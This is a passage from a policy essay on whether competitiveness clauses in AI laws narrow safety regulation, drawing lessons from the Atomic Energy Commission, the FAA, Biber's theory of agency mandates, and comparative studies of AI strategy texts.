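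The safety duties in federal measures depended partly on whose agreement was needed. Trump could sign the December 2025 order alone, and it contained no safety duties for developers. Obernolte needed Democratic votes to override state laws, so he had to accept audits. With Democrats due to take control of Congress in January 2027, supporters of state laws now have less reason to trade them away. This may explain why the revised FRONTIER Act no longer has Obernolte's name on it, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

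Evidence of danger also influenced the proposals. Bullock dates the shift in the debate to Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026, and the coalition's letter cites the summer's incidents with AI agents. The proposals became stricter in those months even though the rivalry with China did not ease.

Schiff's record also counts against the idea that leadership language pushes legislators to rely on users. In April he introduced the LIFT AI Act, which has strong leadership wording, and in December he proposed licensing developers.

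Strict bills are easier to propose than to enact, though. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and any of the three bills would normally need the signature of Trump, who spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI developers. California's SB 1047 also imposed strong duties, and the governor vetoed it.

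## Whether competitiveness wording changes what agencies do

AI agencies have worked under competitiveness clauses for only a few years, but some older regulators have much longer records. Congress once told the US nuclear and aviation regulators to encourage their industries as well as keep the public safe, and later rewrote both mandates.

### Nuclear power as a race

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) "to encourage widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes the AEC's aim as protecting people "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

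*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000) says that Congress acted mostly to keep America's lead in nuclear technology and its prestige abroad. The country did not immediately need the electricity. In 1953, Atomic Energy Commissioner Thomas Murray had warned of a "nuclear power race" that could push energy-poor countries towards the Soviet Union.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Meanwhile, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the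 reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor.

According to Walker, AEC officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry, and they based their rules on the best science available. But they considered growth more urgent, and they found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the reactors.

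By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that a melting core might break through the building around it, so safety depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on those systems to the breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971 its researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break and pumped in the emergency supply. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

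The tests did not prove that real systems would fail, because a real reactor core was 144 inches long and had a different design. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. Utilities were pressing for faster licences at the time, and the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

### Before and after the split

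Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by then that separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. President Ford signed the law in October, and two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, one for safety and one for research and development (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

The timing makes it hard to credit the new mandate with all the improvement. In June 1971, while the AEC still had its duty to encourage the industry, it proposed cutting the radioactive releases allowed from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100. Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory had claimed that the existing limits could cause thousands of cancers a year. Most specialists thought the claim was exaggerated, but the AEC wanted to reassure the public.

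In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived the split at the new safety agency, which had inherited many of the AEC's staff. The agency then tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Two of the biggest changes in nuclear regulation that decade followed public alarm and an accident, with no change in the mandate.

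The split removed one conflict of interest, because the safety regulator no longer had its own reactor programme to protect. Statutory wording also mattered when it set the limits of the AEC's powers. Warm water released from nuclear plants into rivers could harm fish, but in the 1960s the AEC refused to regulate it, arguing that the 1954 act covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. The AEC also opposed bills to widen its powers unless coal and oil plants faced the same rules, because nuclear power would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage.

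Congress eventually gave it the power and extended the rules to most of those rival plants. But Walker gives more of the credit for cleaner rivers to the utilities, which had found that cooling towers cost less than lawsuits and delays.

### The aviation regulator after ValuJet

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to encourage civil aviation and air commerce as well as to regulate safety. In May 1996 a cargo hold fire caused a ValuJet airliner to crash in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Crash investigators had asked the FAA in 1988 to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold, and the FAA had decided against it, largely because of the cost.

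Later that year Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and cut back its duty to promote the industry. The FAA no longer had to encourage air commerce itself, but it still had to encourage aviation. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) quotes the law as it stood in 2000, under which the FAA's head "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce".

In 1998 the FAA finally required fire detection and suppression equipment in cargo holds. The 1996 ValuJet crash explains that decision at least as well as the new wording of the agency's mandate does. The FAA also stayed close to the companies it regulated. In 2008 FAA inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly planes that were overdue for crack inspections, at a time when the agency was calling airlines its "customers". After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and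 2019, critics objected that the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval on its behalf. Congress had encouraged that kind of delegation even though the FAA's mandate put safety first.

Fatal accidents on US airlines also became much rarer after the 1990s, so the FAA's record under the new mandate is mixed. But better aircraft, training and data would probably have brought many of those gains anyway.

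Other regulators with conflicting duties have failed too. A Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* lists the agency that regulated US offshore oil before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill and a Japanese agency that both promoted and oversaw nuclear power. But such disasters don't show how much a dual mandate raises the risk of failure, because agencies that handled two duties competently attract less attention, as do failures by agencies with only one duty.

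### Why agencies neglect what they cannot measure

Biber, a law professor, offers an explanation that does not require officials to be lazy, corrupt or too friendly with industry. Suppose Congress tells a health agency to get hospitals to adopt AI and to protect patients from its mistakes. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Congress cannot watch everything the agency does, so it judges the agency by the results it can see. It can reward good results with money and punish bad ones with hostile hearings.
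2. Adoption is easy to count. Protection is harder, because nobody sees the patient who would have died.
3. If the two tasks help each other, the agency has a reason to do both. A test that persuades nervous hospitals to buy AI also raises the adoption figures.
4. If the tasks compete, as when a safety review delays a purchase, time spent on safety lowers the result that Congress can see and barely improves the one it can't.
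5. The agency therefore does too much of the first task and too little of the second, even if its officials want exactly what Congress wants.

An agency could stop neglecting a goal by finding a better way to measure it, but Biber explains why this often fails. Some goals, such as the beauty of a landscape, are matters of taste. Others are expensive to measure. In the 1980s, one researcher estimated that fully tracking yearly changes in the population of a single bird species in one national forest could cost over $1 million a year. Agencies also pay less than companies, so they tend to attract staff through a sense of mission, and people who joined for one mission may have little interest in measuring progress on another.

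Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. Congress originally told it to protect water supplies and produce timber, then added wildlife and recreation in 1960 and more specific environmental requirements in 1976. The Forest Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s, and was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which lives in old forests. The added legal protections at first changed little in practice. Biber notes that President Reagan and the congressional committees in charge of the budget were also pressing for more timber. The Forest Service had conflicting instructions, and those that came with funding seem to have had more influence.

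The theory predicts that AI safety agencies will favour work that they can count and that helps adoption. Training courses qualify, since attendance is easy to count. So do hacking tests, which produce a score and help companies fix their software. Research on whether a model conceals its aims is hard to count and does little to help adoption. On this account, a competitiveness clause matters only if it leads politicians to reward growth more than they already do. If someone invented a reliable test for concealed aims and agencies quickly adopted it under their existing mandates, that would suggest that the lack of a good measure had been the obstacle.

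Congress can also rank the goals, as it did when it put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment in the national parks, and as Britain's Parliament did for its financial regulator. Biber points out that the agency must still decide how far to pursue the lower-ranked goal. A stronger remedy is to let a second agency with a different mission block the first one's decisions. US wildlife officials have something close to this power over projects that threaten endangered species. Such a veto leads to more litigation and delay, which a competitiveness clause is usually meant to prevent.

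### What large collections of texts can show

Comparing many countries could in principle reveal an effect of wording that studying one country would miss. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies twice, first to list their goals, approaches and principles, and then to mark each item as present or absent. They kept the passage supporting each mark so that others can check their decisions. Skills appeared as part of a goal in 49 strategies, human rights in 23 and national security in 15.

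The gap between skills and rights is only limited evidence that governments seeking leadership prefer training. "Skills" can mean producing more AI engineers, which doesn't help a nurse spot a wrong dose. The method also gives a single sentence the same mark as a chapter with a budget. The sample leaves out strategies unavailable in English, and those may have different priorities.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) used a smaller sample and finer grades. Iluobe and Selvan read strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and other public statements from 2023 to 2026. They graded each strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specifically it described carrying out its plans. They relied on their own judgement because the collection was too small for reliable automated sorting.

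All fourteen strategies scored high on development. On safety, two scored high, five medium to high, one medium and six low. Emphasis on development therefore can't explain why Nigeria's strategy has much more on safety than Senegal's. Safety scores can also differ between documents from the same government. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high, but its speeches scored low.

The African texts also narrow safety in a different direction from recent American and British policy. The risks they discuss are mainly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs, with little about loss of human oversight or the concentration of power. Britain's institute dropped bias from its concerns but kept loss of control. This difference suggests that ambitions for growth don't push safety in one particular direction. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that African governments find near-term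 harms easier to handle because they have identifiable victims and fit existing kinds of regulation, much as Biber's theory would predict.

In *Governance at a Crossroads* (2025), Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues sorted 150 AI bills from the US Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025 into ten themes. They used software that picks out each bill's most distinctive words, then checked the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Responsible and ethical AI was the main theme of 71 bills, and national security was the main theme of 24.

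The software's method, known as TF-IDF, is a poor way to find competitiveness clauses. In its standard form, the weight of a word in a bill is

w = f × log(N / n),

where f is how often the word appears in that bill, N is the number of bills and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose "leadership" appeared in 140 of the 150 bills and "watermark" in five. One mention of "watermark" would then count about 49 times as much as one mention of "leadership". This is sensible for finding out what makes a bill unusual, but it nearly hides a phrase that almost every sponsor includes.

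The Harvard team also interviewed members of Congress, their staff and people in the industry, and found that Republicans had come to prefer "guardrails" to "safety". Someone who counted only the word "safety" could mistake this change in wording for a change in policy.

None of the 150 bills became law, so no agency had to put one into practice. The AI provisions Congress did pass in that period were part of a defence act in December 2024. They included AI courses, recruitment and work on AI security, and put no regulatory duties on companies. This fits the idea that training is easier to pass than regulation, although a defence act would be an odd place for general rules on AI companies.

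Researchers can code policy texts to learn what governments promise and how those promises spread. To show that the texts change what agencies do, they would have to compare the agency's budget, tests and enforcement before and after each text. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than governments can soon deliver, so the most ambitious document may come from a government with nobody to carry it out.

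### The case against racing

Some critics argue that competitiveness is a bad reason to weaken safety even for a government that cares only about national power. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this policy makes sense only if a faster country keeps its lead, regulation slows innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

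Suppose two rival countries each require a three-month safety test. If both drop it, neither gains on the other, and both have untested models. If only one drops it, that country gains three months, but its own hospitals and power stations may be among the first to suffer from a dangerous model. A country should still keep the test if the protection at home is worth more than a three-month lead.

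Abiri argues that leads do not last, citing a fall in the measured gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The American testing center later estimated that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind, which suggests a larger but still short lead. A few months could matter more than Abiri allows if the leading country can use its models to speed up its research. But a country whose models were improving that quickly would also have more reason to test them.

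Abiri cites research on environmental rules, which has generally found that they affect competitiveness little and bring some gains in cleaner technology. This is evidence against the idea that rules always hold an industry back. It is weaker evidence about a rule that delays a frontier model by several months, because a car maker can usually keep selling last year's car while it designs a cleaner one.

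*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. It argues that AI companies and some safety organisations use the race with China to justify looser limits, especially for military AI. They keep engineers' terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but drop the requirements that usually come with them. The paper calls this "safety revisionism".

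The paper's example of a better approach comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks that people already accept. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which ones to accept. A public limit like this would make it harder for an agency to lower its standards unnoticed.

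Nuclear history is less reassuring than this example suggests, because officials were willing to lower safety standards during a technological race. In 1956 the chairman of the AEC's safety panel told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The commissioners then overrode his panel on the Lake Erie reactor and kept the report from people who lived nearby.

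### Rules as a cost and as a source of trust

Business groups reply that heavy or conflicting rules make a country lose its lead. The industry leaders Carvão and colleagues interviewed complained of fragmented state laws and wanted common international standards. Most opposed a new regulator, but they generally accepted that some regulation was necessary and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Like the White House's case against state AI laws, their complaint is a better argument for consistent rules than for light ones.

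In 1955 the AEC commissioner Willard Libby had a similar worry about nuclear power, fearing that "unnecessary regulation" would end it before it got started. But utilities also worried about high costs and about accidents they could not insure against. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on one plant unless the government added more. In 1957 Congress provided another $500 million. In this case the danger itself was discouraging investment, so even a government that cared only about growth would have had to deal with it.

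That episode partly supports the view that safeguards make a country more competitive. Carvão and colleagues, for example, argue that clear standards, outside audits and liability would build trust in American AI at home and abroad. But Congress had reassured investors mainly by moving the cost of an accident to taxpayers, and the insurance did not make reactors safer.

An agency that values safety for the sake of public trust also has a reason to hide bad news. The Atomic Energy Commission kept quiet about its failed cooling tests partly because it feared the public would lose confidence in nuclear power, and its secrecy damaged its credibility when the results came out. Public trust works best as a reason for safety when outsiders can check the results, because the easiest way to keep that trust is then to make the technology safe.

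### Telling the causes apart

Several other things could narrow safety at the same time as a competitiveness clause. Each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | What would point to the wording instead |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | New leaders change practice under the same clause | The same leaders add a clause, and practice then changes |
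| Money | An agency resumes dropped work when its budget rises | A well-funded agency drops work after a new clause |
| Lobbying | Officials cut the duties that companies opposed, with or without a clause | Officials cut protections that no company had opposed |
| Late standards | Duties start once the standards are ready | Governments delay the duties again after the standards are ready |
| New cyber threats | Agencies turn to hacking after the same event, with or without a clause | Only agencies with a clause do so, or they do so before the event |

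The American rules on government AI seem to support the first explanation, because two presidents based different safeguards on the same statute. But the second president also used much stronger language about dominance, so both possible causes changed at the same time. Britain is a better comparison, because its testing institute kept expanding despite a change of governing party and a steady emphasis on economic growth.

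The effect of money is easier to test. Congressional staff told the Harvard team that the American safety institute needed more resources even before the Trump administration renamed it. If Congress doubles the testing center's budget, as the House bill would allow, and the center again publishes full tests of biological risk, lack of money will look like a large part of the problem. If the center spends the extra money on comparing prices instead, its instructions will look more important.

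A former Senate staff member told Carvão and colleagues that AI companies benefit when Congress does nothing. The effects of lobbying are hard to separate from those of a competitiveness clause, because lobbyists can quote the clause. To try to separate them, researchers could compare companies' written requests with successive drafts of a rule. If officials decided to weaken a duty before companies complained about it, lobbying would be a less likely cause.

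Late standards may explain Europe's delay, and that explanation can be tested in December 2027, when the rules for high-risk uses of AI should start. If the standards are ready by then, legislators will have lost their best reason for another delay. Alarm over the cyber threat from Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 helps explain the American order two months later, but it cannot explain why Britain had renamed its institute more than a year earlier, or why both countries' testers had already examined hacking in 2024.

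Politicians who want lighter regulation may write a competitiveness clause and then weaken the rules, so even a clear sequence of events would not show that the clause itself had any effect. Stronger evidence would be a safety rule that officials wanted but dropped because their lawyers said the clause ruled it out, or one that a court struck down for the same reason. South Korea could provide evidence against such an effect. If its science ministry extends protection to job applicants while the act's purpose article stays the same, that would show the article is compatible with both narrow and broad rules.
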